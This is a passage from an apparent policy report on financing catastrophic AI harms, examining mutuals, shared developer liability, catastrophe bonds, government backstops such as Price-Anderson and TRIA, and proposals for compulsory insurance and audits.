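When one earthquake, storm, flood or accident involving radioactive contamination damages several members' plants, NEIL makes those members share a single limit. Suppose an AI mutual did the same with a $2 billion limit. If a common flaw cost each of its five members $2 billion, the mutual would pay each $0.4 billion, leaving $8 billion of the $10 billion loss uninsured. NEIL was similarly cautious with cyber risk. AEGIS's *Cyber Capacity Increased Through New Alliance with NEIL* describes extra cover of up to $25 million per member, with a maximum of $100 million for the whole membership, which four full claims would have used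 up.

### Making solvent developers pay

A mutual needs willing members, but in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, the law student Friedman (2025) proposed a law that would make participation compulsory. If one frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the others would have to pay the rest. Friedman takes the idea from American guaranty associations, through which a state's solvent insurers pay many of the claims that a bankrupt insurer leaves unpaid.

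Suppose a developer goes bankrupt and leaves $20 billion unpaid. Four solvent developers remain, so each owes $5 billion if they share the cost equally. Friedman would instead give riskier developers larger shares. The risk scores below are invented:

| Solvent developer | Risk score | Equal share | Share based on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | $5 billion | $8 billion |
| B | 30 | $5 billion | $6 billion |
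| C | 20 | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| D | 10 | $5 billion | $2 billion |

Victims would receive $20 billion more, but it is less clear whether the law would prevent accidents. If the bankrupt developer has already lost everything it owns, other companies pay the entire extra $20 billion, and the developer's shareholders lose no more than they would have without the law. The law could therefore improve safety mainly by giving the developer's rivals a reason to intervene before an accident.

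Suppose that developer had a 1 per cent chance per year of causing this accident. With equal shares, each of the other four has an expected cost of $50 million a year. They could halve the risk by spending $60 million a year on inspections. None of them would pay for this alone, because each would save only $25 million. If the four split the bill, each would pay $15 million and save $25 million. The law gives them a reason to cooperate, but each would still prefer the other three to pay. They would also need the right to inspect the dangerous developer and some way to make it change its plans.

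Friedman expects developers to solve these problems through safety agreements, outside audits or a mutual insurer. Developers would also have more reason to share safety tools, because a rival that used the tools would be less likely to cause an accident that the others had to pay for. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law's rule of reason, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

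A serious objection is that careful developers would pay for careless ones. Even the safest developer in the table owes $2 billion for an accident it did not cause. Friedman argues that risk-based shares would reward care, but his suggested formula uses computing power, the number of parameters in a model and revenue from AI, which mostly measure size. A large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one, and it could reduce its share by shrinking but not by improving its tests. To reward care, the formula would need a reliable measure of safety, which insurers also lack.

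The record of guaranty associations, through which insurers pay for rivals' failures, is discouraging. Lee, Mayers and Smith (1997), in *Guaranty Funds and Risk-Taking*, found that insurers with outside shareholders held riskier investments after states introduced these associations, while mutuals did not. Evidently, the prospect of sharing losses did not lead insurers to restrain one another enough to prevent this. The comparison with AI is imperfect because insurers' customers may have stopped checking whether their insurer was sound once they knew that others would pay, whereas most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have chosen the developer.

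Friedman's main protection against moral hazard is to make the other developers pay only after the responsible one has used up its own assets. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough, or push its staff and technology towards less scrupulous owners. He therefore considers exceptions, such as having the others pay earlier, as a loan. This would keep a useful company in business, but it would weaken the incentive to take care if managers expected to qualify. Most developers in serious trouble might also claim to be near a breakthrough.

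A very large loss could bankrupt the other developers as well. If four developers split $2 trillion in unpaid damages equally, each would owe $500 billion, more than any developer holds in cash. Even a $5 billion share could bankrupt a small company, and the law would have to specify whether the others must then pay that share. It would also have to define a frontier developer, since a company just below the threshold would owe nothing. Friedman accepts that the scheme would do little if courts rarely held developers liable. The scheme would also give developers a new reason to help one another defeat victims' claims.

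### How a catastrophe bond works

Shared liability and mutuals both take money from an industry that may already be in trouble, whereas a catastrophe bond raises money from outside investors before a loss occurs.

Suppose a developer wants $500 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, which sells $500 million of bonds and puts the proceeds into a collateral account containing safe assets. Each year the investors receive a coupon, made up of the interest on the collateral plus a spread that the developer pays. If a defined disaster (the trigger) occurs before the bonds mature, the vehicle releases some or all of the $500 million to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that part of their principal. Otherwise, they get all their principal back.

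With a 2 per cent chance per year of losing the whole principal and a spread of 10 per cent, the yearly figures are:

- cost to the developer: 10 per cent of $500 million = $50 million;
- expected recovery: 2 per cent of $500 million = $10 million.

The developer pays five times what it can expect to recover. It would pay up to $150 million over three years, with about a 6 per cent chance of the disaster in that time. The price is high partly because the collateral backs only this one risk, unlike an insurer's capital, which backs many.

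Victims could benefit from the collateral even if the developer went bankrupt, but only if the contract required the money to go directly to them. If the money went to the developer, banks and suppliers might claim a share.

### Tying the coupon to safety

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil (2026) propose catastrophe bonds for frontier developers. Each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge that depends on a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Independent assessors would rate the developer's safety practices, and a better rating would lower the surcharge. Testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already produce some of the information such an index would need. Reti runs a start-up that measures AI risk, so he could profit from the idea.

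They assume an expected loss of 2 per cent a year and think developers would have to pay 10 to 14 per cent of the principal. Past catastrophe bonds suggest that investors want an extra return of roughly two to five times the expected loss, and more when the risk is new or poorly understood. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover.

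The safety incentive would be tiny at this scale. Suppose one developer's share of the cover is $100 million, and the best possible rating cuts its annual payment from 14 to 10 per cent of that amount. The developer would save $4 million a year, or about half an hour of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The public rating could matter more than the discount if customers, lenders or regulators also used it.

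### Choosing a trigger

A trigger has to be clear enough that investors and victims cannot argue about it for years. Reti and Weil compare three kinds:

| Trigger | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages above a set amount | Matches the developer's actual liability | Victims may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set value | Fast payment | The event may not match the harm |
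| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set amount | No need to prove which developer was responsible | A developer's own safety has less effect on the outcome |

One proposal combines a technical trigger with a court-based one. A measurable technical failure would move investors' money into escrow, where neither side could use it, and a court would later decide whether to release it. This would stop investors from withdrawing the money during a long lawsuit, but it would not pay victims any sooner than a court-based trigger alone.

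A measurable event is also harder to define for AI than for an earthquake, whose strength and location scientists can record. One reader of the article asked who controls the resources if an account is in a human's name but that person follows an AI system's instructions. The reader also asked what would happen if several developers' systems acted together, or if AI helped someone obtain a biological weapon that a human then released. A narrow trigger could leave victims with nothing after a real catastrophe, while a broad one could make investors lose money over an event that had little to do with AI.

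### Why investors might demand more or stay away

Investors in hurricane bonds can use long weather records to estimate their chance of losing money. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) argue that the lack of comparable data is the central obstacle to insuring AI catastrophes. They propose yearly exercises like those the US Treasury runs for terrorism, in which it describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate the cost. In 2026 the scenario combined a hijacked cargo plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. Such exercises could help investors judge how much damage an AI disaster would do, but they would be much less useful for estimating its probability, which investors also need to price a bond.

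Adverse selection could also raise the price, because a developer has more reason to sell a bond just after an alarming near miss, which investors may not know about. Reti and Weil would therefore require public risk reports and outside audits. They also think that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But the lack of buyers could equally mean that investors did not understand the product.

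Even if the bonds sold, one could infer little about the probability of disaster from their spread. A 10 per cent spread could mean that investors see a 2 per cent chance of disaster and want five times their expected loss, or that they see a 5 per cent chance and want twice their expected loss. Trout and colleagues conclude that bonds cannot replace the expensive work of testing and auditing developers.

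AI bonds would also lack one of the main attractions of hurricane bonds. A storm in Florida usually has little effect on the stock market, so hurricane bonds can hold their value when an investor's shares fall. An AI disaster large enough to trigger a bond would probably lower the price of technology shares on the same day. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against those shares. Investors would presumably want a higher spread to pay for that protection.

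The market for AI catastrophe bonds may stay small. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cover in cyber insurance. If AI bonds reached Reti and Weil's initial maximum of $500 million, they would pay for about 5 per cent of the $9.6 billion left unpaid in the first section's $30 billion example. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover and investors gained confidence. At a 10 per cent spread, $5 billion of cover would cost $500 million a year. Five large developers could afford that between them, but those with the most cash might prefer to keep the risk.

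## What would a government backstop do?

A government backstop is a promise to pay losses above a set level. A developers' pool or a catastrophe bond might raise a few billion dollars, but a government can pay much more because it can borrow after a disaster and repay the debt from taxes over decades. An AI backstop would mainly help victims and insurers. It would make developers more careful only if they had to pay for it and paid less when they reduced the risk. The two American schemes that people most often suggest copying do not work that way.

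### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to persuade private companies to build nuclear power plants. Reactor owners take on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and in return the law caps what they can owe. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the sums available for one accident:

| Source of money | Maximum |
|---|---|
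| The plant's own liability insurance | $500 million |
| Payments from all 95 reactors in the scheme, at $158.0 million each | $15.0 billion |
| A 5 per cent surcharge on those payments | $0.8 billion |
| Total, which is also the liability cap | About $16.3 billion |

The U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability* normally sets the first layer at the amount of cover private insurers are willing to sell, so the layer can grow with the market. It is also cheap, with an average premium in 2025 of about $1.5 million per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That premium is 0.3 per cent of the limit, while insurers suggested 6 to 10 per cent to Trout for catastrophic AI cover.

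Reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first. They don't have to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so the industry would need almost seven years to pay the full amount, and victims might have to wait for much of it.

The owners owe nothing above the cap. Congress would decide whether victims should get more, and the act does not specify a source for the money. The scheme is therefore not much of a government backstop for large reactors today. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of private insurance, but by the early 1980s payments from the owners of other reactors had replaced that promise.

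The scheme has worked quickly on a small scale. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers had money ready by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and young children leave the area. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families, some of whom later returned what they had not spent. The insurers eventually paid about $71 million, and no American accident has reached the second layer.

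The 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, has cost more than $90 billion in damages to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each damaged reactor would set off its own round of payments. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining $42 billion or more.

### What happened to insurance after 11 September 2001

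The insurance industry paid out roughly $32 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001 without going bankrupt. Bram, Orr and Rapaport (2002), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, estimated New York City's losses at $33 billion to $36 billion. About $22 billion of this was property damage and cleanup, and most of the rest was the lost earnings of people who died or could not work. Estimates of the wider economic loss are much higher, but less certain because the United States was already in a recession.

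The shortage of insurance came afterwards. Reinsurers and insurers abandoned terrorism cover, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House advances ABA-backed bill to reauthorize Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), and by early 2002 regulators in 45 states had allowed insurers to exclude it. Trout and colleagues seem to overstate both effects when they write that this froze construction and grounded aviation. The authorities grounded American aircraft for security reasons, and when insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would cut war and terrorism cover, governments replaced it.

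The evidence that a lack of terrorism insurance held back construction is mixed. In 2002 a survey by a property industry group counted $15.5 billion of projects that owners had delayed or cancelled for this reason. But the group wanted a federal programme, and the recession had also reduced demand for new offices. In a 2007 bill, the U.S. Congress still said only that a loss of cover "could seriously hamper" building.

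*An Empirical Analysis of the Economic Impact of Federal Terrorism Reinsurance* (Brown, Cummins and colleagues, 2004) examined share prices while Congress was creating the federal programme. If builders, banks and property companies had badly needed the programme, their shares should have risen as it became more likely, but they mostly fell. This is possibly because investors had already expected the government to help after another attack, and now expected less help.

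### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), passed in November 2002, requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover and promises them federal help with large losses. Under its current terms:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies an event as an act of terrorism, which is possible only if it causes more than $5 million of insured losses.
2. Federal payments begin only if insured losses from certified acts exceed $200 million in a year.
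3. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance involved.
4. The government pays 80 per cent of the insurer's losses above that, and the insurer pays 20 per cent.
5. If insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles owe anything more.

Suppose an insurer with $2 billion of relevant premiums has $1.4 billion of claims. It pays the first $400 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government pays the other $800 million.

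Insurers pay the government no premium for this protection. The Treasury recovers money after an attack through a surcharge on business insurance policies. If an attack causes $30 billion of insured losses and the government pays $12 billion, the Treasury must collect $16.8 billion, which is 140 per cent of what the government paid. But the amount it must collect shrinks once total losses pass a threshold of more than $40 billion, and falls to zero if insurers have borne losses equal to that threshold. The Treasury can then choose whether to recover the rest of its money. Taxpayers are therefore most likely to bear the government's costs after the largest attacks.

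The US federal terrorism insurance programme brought cover back. The broker Marsh found that the share of its large American clients buying terrorism insurance rose from 27 per cent in 2003 to 58 per cent in 2005. No certified attack has ever triggered a payment (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

TRIA expires on 31 December 2027. The House voted in June 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the Senate did the same in September, but the two chambers still had to reconcile their bills. The House version would raise the certification threshold to $10 million starting in 2029, according to Legal Newsline's *House passes bill for insurers against acts of terrorism* (2026). Insurers want an early decision because they are already negotiating policies that run past 2027. BOMA International (2026), which represents property owners, says that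 a lapse of about two weeks in 2014–15 caused technical loan defaults and delayed financing. That lapse was so short that it is weak evidence of what ending the programme permanently would do.

Britain charges for its terrorism backstop in advance. Insurers and the government created Pool Re in 1993, after Provisional IRA bombings in London drove reinsurers from the market. Member insurers pay premiums to Pool Re, which have traditionally been higher for central London than for the countryside. Pool Re pays claims from the fund it has built up, and the Treasury must lend it money if the fund runs out. Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee. It has paid more than £600 million in claims and has never had to use the guarantee.

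### Proposals for an AI backstop

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly against harms too large for private insurers. Every developer that used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to join, and would pay a fee for each training run. If experts thought a new model had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $2 billion. If the developer could halve the risk by spending $500 million on safety, it would save $1 billion in fees. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax.

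The risk estimates would come from a regular survey of independent experts, officials, insurers and the developers themselves. Nobody can check an estimate against disasters that have not happened, so Trout would reward answers by a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

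information score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

If 30 per cent of the experts call a risk high, but on average they predicted that 20 per cent would, the answer "high" scores log(30/20), or about 0.41. People who hold a view tend to give a higher estimate of how common it is than other people do, so an honest answer is the most likely to be rewarded, provided most other people are honest too. The method can't correct a mistake that most of the experts sincerely share.

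Developers would have a reason to give low estimates, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fining any who collude. His proposal to make the fee depend on computing power is a harder problem. He criticises the old federal nuclear fees because they depended on a plant's power output, which gave operators no reason to run it more safely. A fee based mainly on computing power would have the same fault. The survey would have to rate each developer's precautions to avoid this, and outside experts may know too little about them.

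Trout would spend the fees partly on safety research, through a matching formula that favours projects with several backers:

total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Here each *c* is one developer's contribution. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If only one developer contributes and gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. Such matching could pay for research that every developer wants but none would fund alone. But money spent on research is not available for victims, so taxpayers would still have to compensate them after a disaster.

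*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes a backstop that keeps private insurers involved. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would pay for recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the government would reinsure the rarest and largest losses. The pool would be less useful than its nuclear counterpart because it would pay for the losses that private insurers already cover best.

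CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop now but introduce it in stages, after the government has begun collecting data on AI incidents. It prefers the Price-Anderson model, in which public money covers losses beyond those covered by industry money. Fathom, a non-profit organisation that developed the idea of licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, sponsored the paper. Its interest is most obvious where the paper recommends such bodies. CSIS adds that a backstop would cost nothing if it never paid out, but this overlooks the possibility that developers would take more risks because the backstop existed.

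Few people in the industry have publicly asked for such a scheme. According to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, "some industry officials", whom it does not name, want a federal liability backstop. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the economist Tyler Cowen in 2025 that he expected the government to end up as AI's insurer of last resort, though not by writing policies as it had for nuclear power. Later that year he said OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. Such guarantees would protect lenders, whereas a liability backstop would pay for harm to the public. Trout and colleagues, who include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, list government backstops among the ways to cover the worst AI disasters, although not every author endorses every claim.

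### Who would pay for a $100 billion loss

Trout and colleagues suggest an AI version of the nuclear scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, according to CSIS. Suppose the pool holds $20 billion and the government pays everything above it:

| Layer | $10 billion loss | $100 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
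| Industry pool | $9.5 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Government | $0 | $79.5 billion | $979.5 billion |

The government would pay nothing towards a $10 billion loss, but almost 80 per cent of a $100 billion loss. If the pool collected its money as slowly as the nuclear scheme does, it would raise only about $3 billion a year, so the government might have to lend it the rest.

The table leaves out the developer's own assets, as a nuclear-style cap would. Such a cap would greatly benefit a rich developer. Anthropic, for example, could on paper pay the whole $100 billion, but with a cap at $20.5 billion, taxpayers would pay the other $79.5 billion.

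Congress could instead require the developer to pay before the industry and the government do. If the developer could raise $60 billion, the pool would add $20 billion and the public share would fall to $19.5 billion. But the developer might go bankrupt, and victims would then have to wait while a court worked out how much the developer could pay.

A government can offer such cover much more cheaply than an insurer because it doesn't need to hold the money in advance. If the chance of the $100 billion loss is 1 per cent a year, the expected public cost under the cap is $795 million a year. A private insurer that held $79.5 billion in reserve and had to earn 8 per cent on it would need to charge about $7.2 billion a year. Taxpayers would still bear a risk, and could reasonably want more than $795 million a year for it.

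Even a prompt payment of $79.5 billion would not replace the income the country lost in a slowdown. The backstop might make the slowdown milder by keeping insurers in the market, but the evidence from 2001 is too weak to estimate by how much.

### Subsidy and moral hazard

The liability cap in the Price-Anderson Act is a subsidy, since someone other than the plant's owner bears the cost of the worst accidents. Estimates of its size vary widely because they depend on the probability of very rare accidents. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated it at about $22 million per reactor per year under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their method and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at only $600,000 in 2008. A similar subsidy for AI would be even harder to measure.

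A liability cap makes a company less careful only if the company could otherwise have paid more. In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout argues that a cap set well above a developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than is at stake now. He also doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers any more careful. This is a good argument for a high cap, but not for one of $20.5 billion, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic each have several times that much.

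TRIA has cost taxpayers virtually nothing in payments so far, as insurers' trade associations say, but it has given insurers free protection for more than two decades. According to CSIS, Trout and colleagues conclude that the programme works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has caused moral hazard. Moral hazard would probably be greater with AI, because a developer decides how thoroughly to test a model and when to release it, while the owner of an office tower has little influence over whether terrorists attack it.

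Trout replies to such objections that governments already insure everyone against disasters without charging for it, because they cannot credibly promise to refuse help. Within 11 days of the September 2001 attacks, Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover and created a fund for victims. The fund paid out about $7 billion, and nobody had paid a premium for it. If the public will pay anyway, charging developers in advance is better than charging them nothing. But a developer that can only hope for a rescue still has some reason to worry about losses, and a legal guarantee would remove that reason. The case for a backstop therefore depends on its price and conditions.

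Attaching safety conditions to a backstop can partly replace charging for it. The US Department of Energy covers the full nuclear liability of the contractors that run its facilities, up to $16.6 billion per accident. It can fine them for breaking safety rules, and their employees can face criminal charges if they break the rules knowingly and wilfully. An AI backstop could similarly give the government a right to inspect developers and punish unsafe conduct, although the government would need staff who understood what they were inspecting.

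Trout would also give the AI programme an expiry date. Congress has repeatedly extended both American programmes, and Price-Anderson now runs to 2065, so an expiry date is unlikely to end a backstop, but it may move costs to the industry. Renewals of TRIA have raised insurers' deductible from 7 per cent of premiums in the first year to 20 per cent, and cut the federal share from 90 to 80 per cent.

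### Deciding what counts as an AI catastrophe

Even an accident in one building can be hard to classify. The Price-Anderson Act takes away most of an operator's legal defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident, in which half of a reactor core melted, did not qualify because too little radiation had escaped.

TRIA already applies to cyberattacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism, so it might cover some attacks that use AI. It would not cover an ordinary software failure, and it might not cover an AI agent that broke into computers on its own initiative. The original law, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 107–297* (2002), requires that an "individual or individuals" commit the attack in order to coerce civilians or influence the government, and later amendments have kept that requirement.

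For AI, Trout suggests defining a critical event by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat and what was harmed, such as a power grid. He would include events that could easily have caused a catastrophe but did not. CSIS wants the law to specify the kinds of model failure it covers, a minimum total loss and an official who certifies the event. It cites Merck's dispute with its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a loss of about $1.4 billion from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. They did not settle until January 2024.

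A trigger is harder to design when losses are spread over thousands of firms. Suppose a faulty model causes $250,000 of insured losses at each of 20,000 businesses, or $5 billion in total. If 100 insurers share the claims equally, each pays $50 million. Under TRIA's formula, an insurer with $1 billion of relevant premiums has a $200 million deductible. If all 100 insurers were that size, the government would pay nothing, even though the total loss is 25 times the programme's trigger. If a single insurer of that size had sold all the policies, the government would pay $3.84 billion.

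A deductible for the whole industry would solve that problem, but investigators would still have to establish that the 20,000 losses had the same cause. Some businesses might have used an older version of the model, changed its instructions or made mistakes of their own. If the model gave plausible but wrong answers for months, businesses might not know when their losses began. Investigators would need the supplier's records, and the supplier might be the company facing the lawsuits. A backstop could make access to those records a condition of cover.

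Because so many businesses use AI, a broad definition could let insurers pass losses from ordinary cyberattacks or fraud to the government by describing them as AI losses.

### Harms that money cannot repair

Compensation can pay to rebuild a power station or support the family of someone who died, but it can't bring that person back. It is also of little use if the disaster destroys the government or the economy that was supposed to pay. Trout points out that governments, too, are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages they would owe) against threats to human existence.

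A premium could still help because the developer pays it before any harm occurs. It could make a dangerous training run too expensive or pay for research that makes the next one safer. These effects are the main advantage of Trout's fee over a fund that only pays claims.

The right fee would be extremely uncertain. Suppose officials valued each life at $1 million, far below the figures American regulators normally use, and a training run had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The fee would be $8 billion, which would stop many developers from training the model. At a one-in-a-billion chance, the fee would be $8 million, which they could easily afford. Experts can't currently tell these two probabilities apart with any confidence. Where they suspect the risk is at the higher end, a government might sensibly forbid the training run instead of trying to price it.

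## Should the law require AI developers to carry cover?

The most extreme AI risks may be impossible to price, but governments could still require developers to insure against smaller catastrophes. California, New York, Illinois and Connecticut have passed laws on frontier developers, but none appears to require this, and neither do the main AI laws of the European Union and China. A requirement limited to the few largest developers would be worthwhile if they had to carry billions of dollars of cover and the law made clear when they owe damages. Requiring $100 million under today's unsettled liability rules would do very little.

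### When a developer owes damages

A liability policy pays no damages if the victims lose in court. The United States has no general statute on liability for AI, so most victims have to rely on state negligence and product liability law.

Negligence is difficult to prove if a criminal used the model, because the developer can argue that the crime caused the harm. The law leaves an even bigger gap for purely financial losses. American courts generally don't let people recover lost income from a careless company they had no contract with, unless they also suffered injury or property damage. Suppose a faulty AI agent shuts down a payment network for three days, and 50,000 shops each lose $40,000 of profit. The shops lose $2 billion in total, but most would probably have no claim against the developer, so its insurer would owe them nothing, whatever the policy limit.

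Product liability law makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product. In many states, a victim who claims that a product's design was dangerous must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. For a language model, this could mean proving that different training would have prevented one particular answer. Courts also haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim over the chatbot service Character.AI proceed, but only for defects in the app, not for the ideas its chatbots expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

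The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is clearer. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. It explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one if it seems likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so the 50,000 shops would get nothing. The directive doesn't require manufacturers to insure, although it allows member states to set up schemes for the victims of insolvent companies.

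The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped victims sue careless companies. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI system's harmful output. The directive would also have required the Commission to review, after five years, whether insurance was necessary. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Parliament had gone much further in 2020, proposing strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its proposal capped compensation at €2 million for all the deaths and injuries from one operation of a system, and at €1 million for property damage.

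### Existing duties

The table shows what the main AI laws require of frontier developers.

| Place | Main requirements | Duty to insure or prove funds |
|---|---|---|
| California | A published safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | None |
| New York | A published safety framework and incident reports | Apparently none |
| Illinois | Similar to California, plus a yearly independent audit | Apparently none |
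| Connecticut | Protection for whistleblowers | None in the provisions on frontier developers |
| EU | Risk assessments, testing and incident reports for the most powerful general-purpose models | None for developers |
| China | Security assessments and algorithm registration for many public services | None in the 2023 rules on generative AI services |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the compulsory audit the most significant difference between the Illinois law and those of California and New York. This suggests that Illinois does not require insurance, since the law firm would probably have singled out that requirement instead. The EU requires private bodies that certify high-risk AI systems to carry liability insurance, unless a member state takes on their liability. A certifier may therefore need insurance even when the developer whose system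 it checks does not.

Governments already require cover for some narrower uses of AI. California makes companies that test self-driving cars show they could pay a $5 million judgment, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. China's national rules for road tests, issued in 2021, require cover or a guarantee of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) per car. Insurers can offer this cover fairly easily because they know what road accidents cost.

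### Audits instead of insurance

The newer state laws rely more on outside checks than on financial requirements. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly compliance audits. The rules cover auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Insurers could use these reports to price policies, but a developer that passes its audits may still be unable to compensate the people it harms.

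The Illinois law doesn't give victims a new way to sue. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's law also rules out private lawsuits. Victims would still have to win an ordinary negligence or product liability case.

Connecticut's penalties are much smaller than the harms its law describes. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A developer that violates the law's whistleblower protections owes the state at most $1,000 per violation. The version of the Illinois bill that the state's General Assembly published before final passage has the same thresholds for a catastrophe.

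An insurance mandate that reused this definition would leave out some of the losses that worry insurers most. Connecticut's definition applies only if the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover a model that gave thousands of businesses the same wrong answer, even if they lost $10 billion.

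California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers can pay these bodies for an assessment, but the payment can't depend on the result. The companion law creates a public register of AI auditors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of whether a company's controls meet state law.

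Early versions of SB 813 would have protected certified developers from lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out the changes:

- At first, a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its system had a certificate at the time.
- Later, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, leaving the victim to prove otherwise.
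- The final law contains neither protection.

Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury a good audit and still lose, and victims may be able to use a bad audit against the developer. The law also says nobody has to hire an approved body before releasing an AI system, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable.

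Under the original defence, a certified developer could have owed nothing for a serious injury, so its insurer would have owed nothing either. Developers would have had less reason to buy cover and more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

Connecticut will test a similar system in a pilot programme, for which the state can approve up to five verification bodies (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The pilot begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, a company that sells AI audits. These laws may lead to stricter ones. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

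### Four proposals for compulsory insurance

Trout has proposed two insurance mandates. Weil wants compulsory insurance that adds to a developer's own assets. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has also called for compulsory liability insurance, but without proposing a detailed scheme.

| Proposal | Who must buy | Which events | How much | Does self-insurance count? |
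|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Developers of frontier models | Events that cause a catastrophe, or easily could have | No fixed sum; liability capped well above developers' assets | Yes, if developers share losses through a mutual |
| Trout, 2025 | The few developers at the frontier | Named catastrophic risks | About $2 billion or more | A mutual counts, but a captive that insures only its owner does not |
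| Weil | AI developers | Harm for which the developer is liable | No fixed sum, but on top of the developer's assets | No, since it would add no money |
| Bengio | AI developers | Not defined in detail | Not specified | Not specified |

Trout's 2024 proposal would require insurance and change liability law. A developer could no longer defend itself by showing that it had been careful, but it could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the accident or had failed to limit the damage. Liability would also be exclusive to the developer, so victims could not claim from the deployer or the company that supplied the computing power.

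Exclusive liability, which makes only the developer liable for an accident, lets insurers offer the developer more cover with the same capital. If a developer, a cloud company and a hospital each buy $1 billion of cover and any of them might have to pay for the same accident, insurers may have to prepare for $3 billion of claims from one event. The drawback of exclusive liability is that a hospital would owe its patients nothing even if it had ignored the developer's warnings. Trout cites research suggesting that deployers can do less to prevent accidents as AI systems become more autonomous. That may be true of a model's training, but a deployer still decides whether an agent can delete records or move money.

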